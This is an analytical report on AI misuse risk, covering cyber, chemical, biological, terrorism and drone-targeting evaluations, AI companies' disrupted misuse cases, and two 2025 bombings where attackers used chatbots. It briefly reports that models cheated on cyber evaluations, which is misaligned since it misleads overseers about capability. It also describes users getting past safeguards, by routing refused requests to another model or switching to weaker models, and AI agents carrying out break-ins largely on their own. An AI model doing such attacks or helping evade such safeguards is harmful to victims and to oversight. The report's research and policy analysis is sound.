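AISI measures the length of a task by the time a human expert would need for it. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of task models can manage was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised that to 4.7 months. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did substantially better than either trend predicted.

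By then, AISI's set of short tasks was too easy to measure the best models properly. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even under a tight limit on computing. Without that limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a task length.

AISI also has harder tests called cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described a significant improvement on such attacks. A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview then completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and a second range, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts. Because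 a model can improve between versions, a single test before release can go out of date even if no new model appears.

Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models of similar ability and found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, a few days before its developer released the weights. (CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is AISI's American counterpart.) Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps of "The Last Ones", while the most capable US models averaged 28.5. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting a test of exploit writing, but it never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, which the leading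 models did in about 20 of 41 tasks.

Kimi K3 completed the whole range once in ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be from under 1% to about 45%. Even a 10% success rate might be enough for a criminal who can attack many small companies and needs only a few to be vulnerable.

Real networks are harder to attack than "The Last Ones". The model starts with access to the test network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. The test network has no active defenders, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. Its designers also built in a route to the end, which a real network may not have. These differences are a weaker objection than they were in the spring, because AISI has since tested models on a better-protected network, the one that two newer OpenAI models broke into without human help.

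Scores can also be too high or too low. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the answer by a route the testers didn't intend may get credit for a skill it lacks. AISI has also shown that limits on computing can make a model look less capable than it is.

People who have used these models for real work say the models need more human help than the test results suggest. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that the benefit may depend on how well people direct the models and check their output. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* likewise warns that tests in artificial settings show only a limited amount about real use. Both sources are mainly about defenders, who have to be careful with their own systems, while attackers can tolerate more mistakes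 as long as the mistakes don't get them caught.

### A chemistry quiz

The most widely reported public test for chemical weapons, WMDP-Chem, is much simpler. It is the chemistry part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of multiple-choice questions from 2024. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) describes it as a test of whether researchers have removed dangerous knowledge from a model. Its 408 questions cover general chemistry, synthesis and chemicals with both legitimate and harmful uses. The full set also has about 1,270 questions on biology and 1,990 on cybersecurity.

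The scores below come from the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a coding model from Meta, and from Krishna and colleagues' report on Amazon's Nova 2.0 Lite.

| Model | WMDP-Chem score |
|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.3% |
| Nova 2.0 Lite | 71% |
| Nova Premier | 66% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 65.9% |
| Code World Model | 64.6% |
| Nova 1.0 Pro | 63% |

Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The scores of all these models clearly reflect some knowledge of relevant chemistry. With 408 questions, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way, so the test can't show which of the top two models is better.

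A high score on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of danger. The model has to recognise the correct answer in a short list, while an attacker has no list and may not know what to ask. Many of the facts may also be in textbooks, and the test doesn't compare the model's answers with what a person could find without AI. It also gives almost no information about whether a model would help an attacker, because the questions seldom trigger a refusal. Of the four models in the Meta report, only gpt-oss-120b refused any of the chemistry questions, and it refused 1.7% of them.

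A low score would be more useful, since a model that fails a basic quiz is unlikely to guide anyone through the harder parts of the work. But models now score too well for the test to provide that reassurance. Its questions have also been public for more than two years, so some models' training data may include them.

Few stronger chemical tests are public. Krishna and colleagues describe one in which a model must identify chemicals from pictures of their structure, assess the hazards and judge the appropriate response. Nova 2.0 Lite scored between Amazon's two older models. This test covers chemical knowledge more broadly, but the model still only answers questions. Companies and governments may have better tests that they keep private for security reasons.

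Biology has far more tests than chemistry. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model from the American company Reflection, includes four written biology tests and practical tasks for agents. SecureBio supplied expert scores for comparison on several of them. On 100 questions about laboratory work with human pathogens, Beam scored 61% and expert biologists 31%, and all 13 models in the comparison beat the experts. On the text-only part of a virology test, Beam scored 52% and the experts 21.1%. These scores at least show that the models know more than most specialists about the questions asked. A score of 76.5% on WMDP-Chem has no expert score to compare it with, and the higher percentage does not show that models are better at dangerous chemistry than at dangerous biology.

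### Explosives and other terrorist methods

In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) announced the first public benchmark specifically for terrorism. Tech Against Terrorism is a London-based non-profit that works with governments and technology companies. It put almost 2,500 prompts to 27 models and graded the answers. Full refusals made up 57% of responses. Another 15% began with a refusal but then gave the requested content, so counting only opening refusals would have made the models look much safer than they were.

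Tech Against Terrorism judged that about a third of all responses gave usable help beyond an ordinary web search. Its researchers ran searches equivalent to each prompt, compiled what a competent person could have found in a similar time, and graded how much the response added. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, they also considered whether the answer was accurate, since a confident but wrong answer isn't useful.

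The grading includes a baseline, which is an advantage over WMDP-Chem. But it compares only two pieces of text, and no one tried to use the answers. "Uplift" here therefore means better information, which is a weaker result than a better plan or a successful attack. A clearer explanation of something the attacker already understood would count as uplift even if it changed nothing.

The headline figure is also an average across models, and most people use only a few of them. Two of the 27 were open-weight models with their safeguards removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model received the same number of prompts and all the compliant answers from those two were usable, the rate for the other 25 would be a little over a quarter. Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest. Whether a model was open or closed did not determine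 how well it did, though people can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model.

Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons and getting firearms. Developers may have trained their models hardest to refuse requests about the most recognisable threat. The difference could lead someone who can't get help with one weapon to switch to another, although the benchmark has no data on that.

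These rates would probably be lower for a persistent user, because each test was a single question in English, while RAND's participants often kept going after a refusal. Compliance also ranged from 17% to 42% depending on how requests with the same technical content were worded. The benchmark covered only 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse that Tech Against Terrorism had identified. If the prompts were spread evenly, each kind had around 95 responses, or three or four per model. That is enough for a rough average across all models, but too little to judge how well any one of them handles explosives.

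Outside experts have questioned how much difference the answers would make. In *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, points out that instructions for bombs and printed guns are already fairly easy to find, and doubts that faster access makes attacks more successful. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, accepts that a determined person will find most of the information, but worries that a chatbot can coach that person, which a manual can't. The benchmark doesn't measure this, because coaching takes a long conversation and every test ended after one answer.

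### Conventional weapons and finding targets

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (September 2026) tests how well models can identify and locate people, and how well they can write software that controls simulated drones. In the main drone test, each model wrote its own code and revised it after every flight. The table shows how often the drone hit its target in the easiest of nine settings and across all nine.

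| Model | Easiest setting | All nine settings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 20% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 70% | 13% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 53% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 15% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0.7% |

The stronger models could do the easy versions reliably, but no model could do the hardest ones consistently. Each model had only five separate trials per setting, so the gap between the two Mythos models may be due to chance. The gap between the top three and the bottom two is too large to be due to chance. Kimi K3, the only open-weight model in the table, was much closer to the leaders on another drone task. In that task's easiest setting, it succeeded in 83% of flights, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5 succeeded in nearly all.

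Anthropic roughly compared Mythos Preview with humans on the tests of finding people. The model's guesses about where a photograph was taken had a median error of 37 kilometres, compared with 151 kilometres for the best players of an online geography game, though the players saw different pictures and could look around the scene. Speed may matter more than accuracy here. Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes to analyse a collection of simulated social media posts that a person would need about two and a half hours just to read.

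Anthropic acknowledges that it did not measure uplift directly. The drone tests don't show what an engineer could build without AI, using existing software. The flights were simulated, with simpler images than a real camera would produce, and real builders would still need materials and manufacturing equipment. But the models worked alone, without the internet or a person to correct their mistakes, so Anthropic regards the results as a minimum. It also reports in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that it has added new filters for requests about high-yield explosives and weapons development.

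The tests say more about armed groups and states with engineers than about a lone attacker. They don't cover making bombs or using guns.

### How well researchers test each domain

| Domain | Strongest public test of models alone | Comparison | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Whole attacks on practice networks | Expert completion times and other models | Active defenders |
| Biological | Written troubleshooting and computer-based tasks | Expert scores | Laboratory work |
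| Chemical | Multiple-choice and image questions | Other models | Practical work and a human baseline |
| Explosives | Graded answers to harmful requests | Web search | Whether anyone could use the answers |
| Drones | Control software in simulation | Other models | Real hardware and a human baseline |

Cyber testing is by far the strongest, because a practice network can be both safe and realistic, which no test of a bomb or a poison can be. That doesn't explain why chemistry testing lags so far behind biology testing, for which researchers have written hundreds of troubleshooting questions without publishing a recipe. Chemists could write the same kind of test and compare the models' scores with those of working chemists. Graders could also check the models' answers against a web search, as Tech Against Terrorism did.

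The amount of testing also bears little relation to how often attackers use each weapon. Explosives are the most common, and chemical attacks far outnumber biological ones. Biological weapons have received more attention because their worst case is much worse, which is a reasonable basis for setting priorities. But because so few tests have covered chemical weapons or explosives, the lack of alarming results for them is weak evidence of safety.

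## Misuse that AI companies have found on their own platforms

AI companies can examine accounts they suspect of breaking their rules, which gives them some evidence of who tries to misuse their models and what those people want. Tests of what a model can do don't provide this evidence. In September 2026, Anthropic reported on operations it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* calls the report Anthropic's most detailed account of misuse so far. It covers cyberattacks, conventional weapons and biology, so readers can compare three domains using cases from one company.

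The cases in those domains all involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, not Claude Mythos or Claude Fable, so the report doesn't show what attackers might do with the strongest models.

### How Anthropic measures uplift

In its section on cyberattacks, Anthropic describes uplift as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI", and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. It doesn't define these terms exactly, but judging by its examples, speed is how quickly attackers get from one stage to the next, scale is how many victims they can handle, and depth is how far they get into each victim's systems and data. In the formula for expected harm, more speed and scale would mean more attempts per year, and more depth would mean more harm per success. AI could also raise the chance of success, which isn't one of the three.

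Anthropic can't compare these operations with what the same attackers would have done without AI. It can see that a group took over a company's systems in three hours, but it can't tell whether the group would have needed four hours or three days without AI. Its investigators rely on their own sense of what such operations used to require. They know the field well, so their judgement has some value, but they haven't measured how much AI helped.

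Anthropic also chose its cases because they were notable and new, and it warns that they aren't typical. They show that certain kinds of misuse can happen, but nobody can use them to estimate how many people misuse Claude or how much it helps the average attacker.

### Cyberattacks

Anthropic gives the most detail on cyberattacks. The table shows four of the operations.

| Attackers | Organisations targeted | Some of what they obtained |
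|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | More than 20 | Email from at least eight organisations and over 300,000 national identity records |
| Data-theft affiliates | Many, through several separate operators | Over a terabyte of data from one company and the data of about 200 customers of another |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two students | About 50 | Students' personal data and citizen records |
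| One French-speaking activist | 42 | Internal access to at least 14 organisations |

The Russian group mainly targeted Ukrainian and European governments, diplomats and drone manufacturers. Anthropic's findings are consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a well-known espionage group. AI helped at every stage, from choosing targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. It monitored whether security products had started to recognise the group's malicious software, and rebuilt the software when they had. Defenders normally gain time when they learn to recognise an attacker's tools, because the attacker has to make new ones. Anthropic thinks AI could now let capable attackers rebuild their tools faster than defenders can respond, "at least in theory".

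The data-theft operators appear to be affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. One affiliate obtained access credentials for more than 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another case, an attacker went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. The operators often didn't understand the systems they were attacking. They gave the AI a general goal and let it work out the details.

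Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers", and that a year earlier campaigns like these would have required many skilled people. Its cases only partly support this. The Russian group seems to be an experienced state operation, and ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts. The two students were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking. The activist is the best example of someone who might not have managed without Claude. This person tested and attacked dozens of organisations and built a search engine for stolen personal data, apparently within a few months. But Claude did so much of the work that it's hard to tell how skilled the person already was.

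The conclusion also seems to conflict with RAND's randomised trial, in which chatbots did not turn beginners into capable hackers in a day. The results could differ because the attackers in Anthropic's cases had weeks or months and mostly used agents. They could also differ because of selection, since RAND counted everyone who failed, while a report about notable attacks is unlikely to include a beginner who gets nowhere with Claude.

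The evidence for gains in speed and scale is more convincing. The attacks were mostly of familiar kinds, and people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them, but AI did much of the work in between. Anthropic argues that this lowers the cost of each attack while leaving the possible reward about the same, which makes it worthwhile to attack targets that weren't worth the effort before. This would be what Murray and colleagues call volume uplift in their risk models. Some attackers didn't pay for the AI. The activist worked for a month using other customers' access, and some ShinyHunters affiliates used their victims' AI accounts for further attacks.

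More autonomy didn't always mean more harm. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step.

### A year of banned accounts

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They compared each account's activity with a standard catalogue of attack techniques and recorded 13,873 observations. Studying many accounts avoids some of the problems of hand-picked cases.

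Most of the 832 accounts used AI to prepare attacks. About two thirds used it to develop malicious software, while only 54 (6.5%) used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Most were already using agents, with 80% misusing Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the person posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible impact. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

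The score doesn't measure uplift. Guru and colleagues add its three parts together so that they notice a dangerous case even when one part is missing. A skilled attacker who has broken into a hospital could therefore score fairly high even if the model contributed little. They state that the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed. They also find that people who use AI for certain activities inside a victim's network have higher scores, but this is partly because the scoring gives those activities extra weight.

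Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise from 33% to 56%. It could in principle explain all of it. Suppose 1,000 people misuse a model in each half of the year, 300 of them seriously. In the first half, the company catches one in five, whether their misuse is serious or not, so it bans 200 accounts, 60 of them (30%) for serious misuse. In the second half, it catches half of the serious misusers and still one in five of the rest, so it bans 290 accounts, 150 of them (52%) for serious misuse. The share rises by about as much as it did in the real data, even though people misuse the model in the same ways as before.

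Some evidence suggests that behaviour did change. People in the second half asked for less help with building tools and more help with tasks that suggest they were already inside a network. That fits the September cases and the general move from chatbots to agents. But better detection could also have affected this comparison, because investigators who learn to look for activity inside networks will find more of it.

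The 832 accounts are also only some of those that Anthropic banned. Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to classify, which probably favours people who did a lot before Anthropic stopped them. They treat each account as one attacker, although a single group can hold several. The rising share of serious cases is not evidence for their other claim, that the total number of attackers is growing.

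They also found that attackers' technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of their risk score, with a correlation of 0.28, where 1 is a perfect match. If skill still determined what people could do with AI, we would expect a stronger relationship. But the same selection problem applies here, because unskilled people who achieved little may have left too little detail to be included.

### Rockets, drones and paperwork

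Anthropic hadn't reported on conventional weapons before. It now describes six cases:

- A group in Yemen worked on guided rockets and missiles.
- Freelancers in Russia wrote software for a swarm of attack drones. They tested it in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards.
- A user in China drafted a technical specification and a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to intercept torpedoes.
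- Another user in China built software for jamming radar and deciding which air defences to attack first. Partway through, the user changed the example scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan.
- A procurement manager in Russia looked for suppliers of goods with both civilian and military uses and wrote the paperwork.
- A defence writer in China collected public information about foreign microwave weapons and their suppliers.

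In the first four cases, the users were developing weapons. Anthropic writes that they already had access to the hardware and expertise in it, and that Claude helped them build and refine the software. In the last two, Claude did clerical procurement work and assisted with research.

The Yemeni case went furthest. The users were in territory controlled by the Houthis, a rebel movement backed by Iran, according to Associated Press' *Users in Houthi-Held Yemen Tried to Develop Advanced Weapons With AI* (2026). They had three programmes: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile that they hoped would fly more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that was meant to include a hypersonic design. Anthropic has no evidence that the group put a working weapon into service.

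The group used Claude Code in place of human software engineers, running several copies at once and giving each a job, such as writing code, doing research or checking another copy's work. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group fired a guided rocket, but the test appears to have failed, and within hours the users asked Claude why.

AI may have helped the group even though its test failed. The fault could have been in the hardware, and a group that can start diagnosing a failure the same day may reach its next test sooner. The group might also have reached a test without AI, because it had engineering knowledge, materials and somewhere to launch a rocket, and it might have found human programmers instead. AI most likely helped by reducing the number of people and the time the group needed, but Anthropic doesn't estimate by how much.

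The account bans may also have come too late to stop the work. The group had already built simulation tools that run offline without Claude. The user who wrote the radar-jamming software had a second AI model running on an internal network, and Anthropic couldn't switch that model off.

All six cases involve armed groups, defence industries or people who hoped to work for them. Anthropic's definition of conventional weapons includes bombs and firearms, but none of the cases is about a homemade bomb or a mass shooting, so they provide little evidence about lone attackers.

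### Scientists with unclear intentions

The biology cases are harder to interpret, because the users were working scientists and Anthropic doesn't assert that any of them intended harm. Three cases involved research on viruses and two involved toxins. All of the work could help develop medicines or vaccines, and some of it could also help someone make a weapon. Anthropic was concerned by the combination of the subject, links to military or state programmes, and the users' efforts to hide where they were. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries.

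One scientist exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about a bird flu virus. Anthropic's filters block high-risk biology on its stronger models, so the scientist used two of the weakest, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that the uplift was limited and mostly clerical. But it counted data analysis and help with designing studies as clerical work, and many scientists would consider those part of the research itself. Its better argument for low uplift is that these models perform well below expert level in biology.

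In another case, a much stronger model, Opus 5, drafted a complete grant application for virus research in about an hour, which is very fast for such a document. The filters didn't block it because the research concerned ways of weakening a virus. The scientists would still need the same laboratory, samples and skills to do the research, so this case is better evidence of how fast AI can write than of how much it speeds up experiments.

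The filters also allowed most of the work in the two toxin cases. Anthropic designed them to keep novices from making known biological weapons with potentially catastrophic effects, not to screen trained scientists studying new molecules. A filter can't determine from a technical question whether the person asking wants to make a painkiller or a poison. Anthropic concludes that it should offer its most advanced biology help only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked.

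For *Anthropic report*, Gounder (2026) asked biosecurity experts about the cases. Gregory Koblentz of George Mason University said nobody could tell from the cases whether the research was connected to a weapons programme. The viruses already cause disease in parts of the world, so there are good reasons to study them, and the US military also funds research on infectious diseases. Koblentz accepted that scientists who hide their identity may be part of something secret, but said they may also just want the best tools for their careers. A second expert, whom Gounder does not name, thought the cases could involve legitimate researchers getting around a ban on their country.

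Anthropic's conclusion is similar. It presents the cases as evidence that state-linked scientists doing sensitive research want American models and will go to some trouble to get them, not as evidence that Claude is bringing a biological attack closer. In a separate check of 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it was concerned about, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

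Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, was more worried about the lack of rules. According to Gounder, he credited Anthropic with catching the attempts and making them public, but pointed out that both steps were voluntary and that no US policy requires companies to assess their models for such risks. In *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), Inglesby said the public needs to know that the most powerful models are being reviewed for serious national security risks.

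The five cases provide some evidence about trained people, whom no published laboratory trial has studied. They show that such people find AI useful enough to use for weeks at a time, but not that it made any experiment succeed that would otherwise have failed.

### What AI replaced in each domain

| Domain | Work that AI took over | What people still supplied | Furthest known result |
|---|---|---|---|
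| Cyber | Finding targets, writing tools, breaking in, sorting stolen data | Choice of targets, review, extortion | Many completed thefts |
| Conventional weapons | Programming, technical writing, procurement research | Hardware, engineering knowledge, testing | One rocket test, apparently a failure |
| Biology | Data analysis, study planning, writing, computer-based design | Training, laboratories, samples | Research documents and computer designs |

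AI carried out most stages of the cyberattacks, and the attacks caused damage. In the other two domains, it worked on the stages done on a computer. Those stages matter, since a guided rocket can't steer without software, but the rest still need equipment and physical work.

This fits the controlled tests, in which AI agents could complete whole attacks on practice networks, while laboratory novices with AI were no more likely to finish the main sequence of tasks than novices without it. The company cases suggest that the same difference holds for real groups with money, training and months to work. They are weaker evidence than a trial because Anthropic can see a break-in as it happens, but learns about a laboratory or a launch site only from what users choose to mention. Some of the difference between domains could therefore reflect what Anthropic can see.

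In all three domains, AI mostly did work that people could have hired someone else to do. That may save a government only money and time, but it could matter more to a criminal or an underground group, because each new recruit might inform on the others. An AI system removes that danger, but the company that runs it could detect the misuse if it is monitoring use.

### Why there are no chemical cases

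Anthropic's report has no section on chemical weapons. The two toxin cases come closest, since toxins are poisons made by living things, but Anthropic files them under biology. The report may lack a chemical weapons section because people don't use AI for such weapons, but there are at least three other possible explanations.

People may be using AI to work on chemical weapons without Anthropic noticing. Questions about dangerous chemicals can seem to come from students or factory workers, much as the biology questions looked like ordinary science. Anthropic describes its filters for biology and conventional weapons, but doesn't describe in comparable detail how it looks for chemical misuse.

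Anthropic may also have found cases it didn't publish. It chose the most notable and novel examples, and a clumsy attempt to make a known poison might not qualify. It might hold back other cases for security reasons or because the police are still investigating.

Alternatively, companies may find more biological than chemical misuse because they look harder for it. Bettelheim and Owens report on a survey of more than 100 national security experts whose top concern was biology that could start a pandemic, not chemical attacks. A company that shares this view will assign more investigators to biology.

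Chemical attacks have far outnumbered biological ones, so if the cases companies have found reflected what attackers want, we would expect more of them to be chemical. Low demand for chemical weapons is possible, but this history gives little reason to assume it.

The other categories show that a lack of reported cases is weak evidence that no misuse has occurred. Anthropic believes that no company had publicly shared evidence of possible biological weapons misuse on its platform before September 2026. Anthropic's own reports did not include conventional weapons until the same month. Individuals have also used chatbots while preparing bombings, but none of Anthropic's six weapons cases is of that kind.

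### What other companies have found

Other companies' reports mainly support the findings on cyberattacks. In February 2026, Google wrote that it had not yet seen state-backed hackers or influence campaigns achieve "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape". By May, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers as moving towards using AI on an industrial scale. In September, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reported a further warning from Google that criminals and states were using AI to automate and expand their attacks. In November, Google said that attacks by AI agents had crossed "a significant threshold", as attackers moved from simple prompts to groups of agents working on their own.

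Google's agreement is valuable because Google also has evidence from beyond its own Gemini models. Its Mandiant business helps organisations that have been hacked, so it can find attacks that used any company's AI, or none, while Anthropic mostly sees people who use Claude. The change in Google's tone also makes it less likely that Anthropic's findings come only from Anthropic's better detection.

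But both companies have something to gain from these reports. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), a notice about the November findings, also promotes a Google security product that uses Gemini. Anthropic's report presents the company's models as powerful and its investigators as effective. These interests are a reason to give more weight to specific details, such as dates and numbers of victims, than to general statements about a new era, though they don't make the findings false.

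Microsoft provides a more direct check on one case. Anthropic notes that Microsoft published a report in July 2026 on a method the Russian group used to reach people through hotel internet connections, so two companies separately found the same kind of attack. But Anthropic cites the report for the method of attack, not for how much AI contributed to it.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, covers two propaganda campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian, and no weapons. OpenAI has published misuse reports for two and a half years and selects the subjects of each, so the absence of weapons from this one is no more informative than the absence of chemical cases from Anthropic's.

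There is no second company report on conventional weapons or biology to compare with Anthropic's. Outside experts can question Anthropic's interpretation, but they can't examine the conversations, and the company has withheld most of the details they would need to check the biology cases.

### People the companies can't see

A case appears in a company's report only if the attacker used that company's model, the company noticed, investigators learned enough to understand what happened, and the company decided to publish. Published cases are probably more dramatic than typical misuse, but they may also be less dangerous than the worst cases, because the most careful attackers are the hardest to notice.

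Open-weight models are the largest gap in company records of misuse, because developers have no record of what people do with models they run on their own computers. Better safeguards on commercial models could push more people who misuse AI towards open-weight models, and company records would then show misuse falling while the real amount stayed the same.

The first biology case shows how easily people can switch models. A company had built a platform that gave scientists in blocked countries access to American models. If Claude would refuse a request, the platform sent it to a competitor's model. Gounder points out that Anthropic didn't name the competitor or say whether its model answered. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator was back within days.

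A refusal makes almost no difference if the user gets equally good help elsewhere, but it does reduce the uplift if the alternative is worse, as it was for the bird flu researcher who had to use weaker models. Telling which of these happened requires following what users do after a company turns them away. Anthropic could do this in a few cases because the users came back or were still using its other models, but it usually can't see what people do once they leave.

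## Bombings and plots in which attackers used chatbots

Police can find out things about an attacker that an AI company can't, because they search homes, question relatives and recover chats with any company's model. They often learn what other help the attacker had. The two best-documented attacks in which the attacker used a chatbot are American bombings from 2025, and both attackers also had other important resources.

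### The Las Vegas explosion

On January 1, 2025, a rented Tesla Cybertruck exploded outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. The driver, 37-year-old US Army Green Beret Matthew Livelsberger, shot himself just before the blast. Seven people had minor injuries and the hotel had almost no damage, according to the Associated Press' *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT to plan* (2025).

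Livelsberger used ChatGPT to help plan the Cybertruck explosion in Las Vegas. Kevin McMahill, the local sheriff, called this a "game-changer" and said it was the first case he knew of in the United States in which ChatGPT had helped someone build a device (Michigan Public, *Man who exploded Cybertruck in Las Vegas used ChatGPT in planning*). OpenAI replied that ChatGPT's responses contained information already public on the internet and warnings against harmful or illegal activity (Carrier Management, 2025).

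McMahill's and OpenAI's statements can both be true, since McMahill was describing what Livelsberger used and OpenAI what he could have used instead. In the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025), a reporter put Livelsberger's 22 questions to ChatGPT and got detailed answers to 21 in under eight minutes. David Gunkel, a philosopher of technology, told the newspaper that with a search engine Livelsberger would have had to sort through results and read documents to find the same information. That might have taken an evening, but he asked his questions five days before the explosion, so the time he saved probably didn't determine whether the attack went ahead.

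Andrew Maynard, who studies new technologies at Arizona State University, saw nothing in the chats that Livelsberger couldn't have found elsewhere. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thought some of the answers were clearly ones a model should refuse to give. Pierson's criticism of the safeguards holds even if Maynard is right, because a company can fail to enforce its own rules without making an attacker more capable.

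It is harder to judge how much Livelsberger's military background mattered. An official from the US agency that investigates explosives said the device was less sophisticated than he would expect from someone with that experience, according to Fortune (2025). ChatGPT clearly didn't make him an expert bomb-maker, but it could have filled a gap in his knowledge, because the public accounts don't establish how much the army had taught him about explosives. A week after the attack, officials were unsure exactly what had set off the explosion, so they could hardly trace it to any particular answer from ChatGPT.

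McMahill believed that Livelsberger had wanted to do more damage and that the truck's steel sides absorbed much of the force. *Report urges changes after Cybertruck explosion in Las Vegas* (Las Vegas Review-Journal, 2025) describes a police review that concluded the attack could have caused mass casualties. The low harm therefore isn't evidence that the plan or the chatbot's help was harmless.

### The Palm Springs bombing

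On May 17, 2025, 25-year-old Guy Edward Bartkus set off a car bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reports that he killed himself and injured four people. The blast wrecked the clinic, but its stored embryos survived. Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz (2025) report in *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* that officials said it was possibly the largest bomb scene ever in Southern California.

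Bartkus researched explosives with an AI chat application in January, nearly four months before the attack. But he also had human help, according to the Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*. Prosecutors alleged that Daniel Park, who shared Bartkus's belief that people should not be born, sent him large quantities of explosive ingredients. Three days after the chats, Park came to stay for two weeks, and Bartkus's relatives said the two men ran experiments in the garage.

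Park started buying those ingredients in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Investigators who searched his home found handwritten notes on explosives, including one describing an explosive similar to the bomb used in Oklahoma City in 1995. The men had met through online forums and, according to their relatives, had been visiting each other for at least a year. Without the chatbot, Bartkus would still have had the supplies, the notes, a partner to practise with and more than three months after the visit to look up anything he didn't know.

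No public evidence shows that the chatbot's answers changed the design. AI may still have made the blast bigger, which would increase the harm from a successful attack but not the chance of success. The two men's experiments also showed them what happened when they tried their ideas, which the chatbot couldn't do.

This account relies heavily on one affidavit. The Justice Department notes in its announcement that a criminal complaint is "merely an allegation". Park died in federal custody the same month he was arrested, according to KIRO 7, so the claims about him were never tested at trial.

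The attack also appears as *Incident 1104* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI. The entry names both men as users of the chatbot, whereas the Justice Department attributes the research to Bartkus alone. An automated classifier has listed AI as the main cause and labelled the outcome "unintentional", even though a suicide bombing is intentional. The entry also refers to the legal "but-for" standard of causation, under which something caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. On the public evidence, the Palm Springs bombing probably would have happened without the chatbot.

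### A bomb-maker without a chatbot

Anders Behring Breivik, the Norwegian extremist whom Brent and McKelvey discuss, killed 77 people on July 22, 2011. His bomb in Oslo killed eight, and he shot the other 69 at a youth camp, as Associated Press' *Norway* (2014) reports. He had always meant to act alone and had prepared for several years, according to a Times Higher Education review of a study based on 220 hours of interviews with him.

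Brent and McKelvey cite Breivik to argue against the idea that the need for tacit knowledge protects us. He did complex chemical work to make his explosive, apparently without an in-person mentor.

However, his success also means the baseline risk from explosives was already high before chatbots existed. Brent and McKelvey's argument is stronger for weapons whose instructions are hard to find or follow, but a determined amateur's success with a bomb is weak evidence about whether amateurs could make a virus.

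Breivik's case shows that a self-taught person can build a bomb, but not how often such people succeed. Others may have tried to follow similar instructions and given up or failed, and there is no count of them. If most of them fail because they misread the instructions or can't tell what has gone wrong, a chatbot that answers questions could help many of them, even though Breivik didn't need one.

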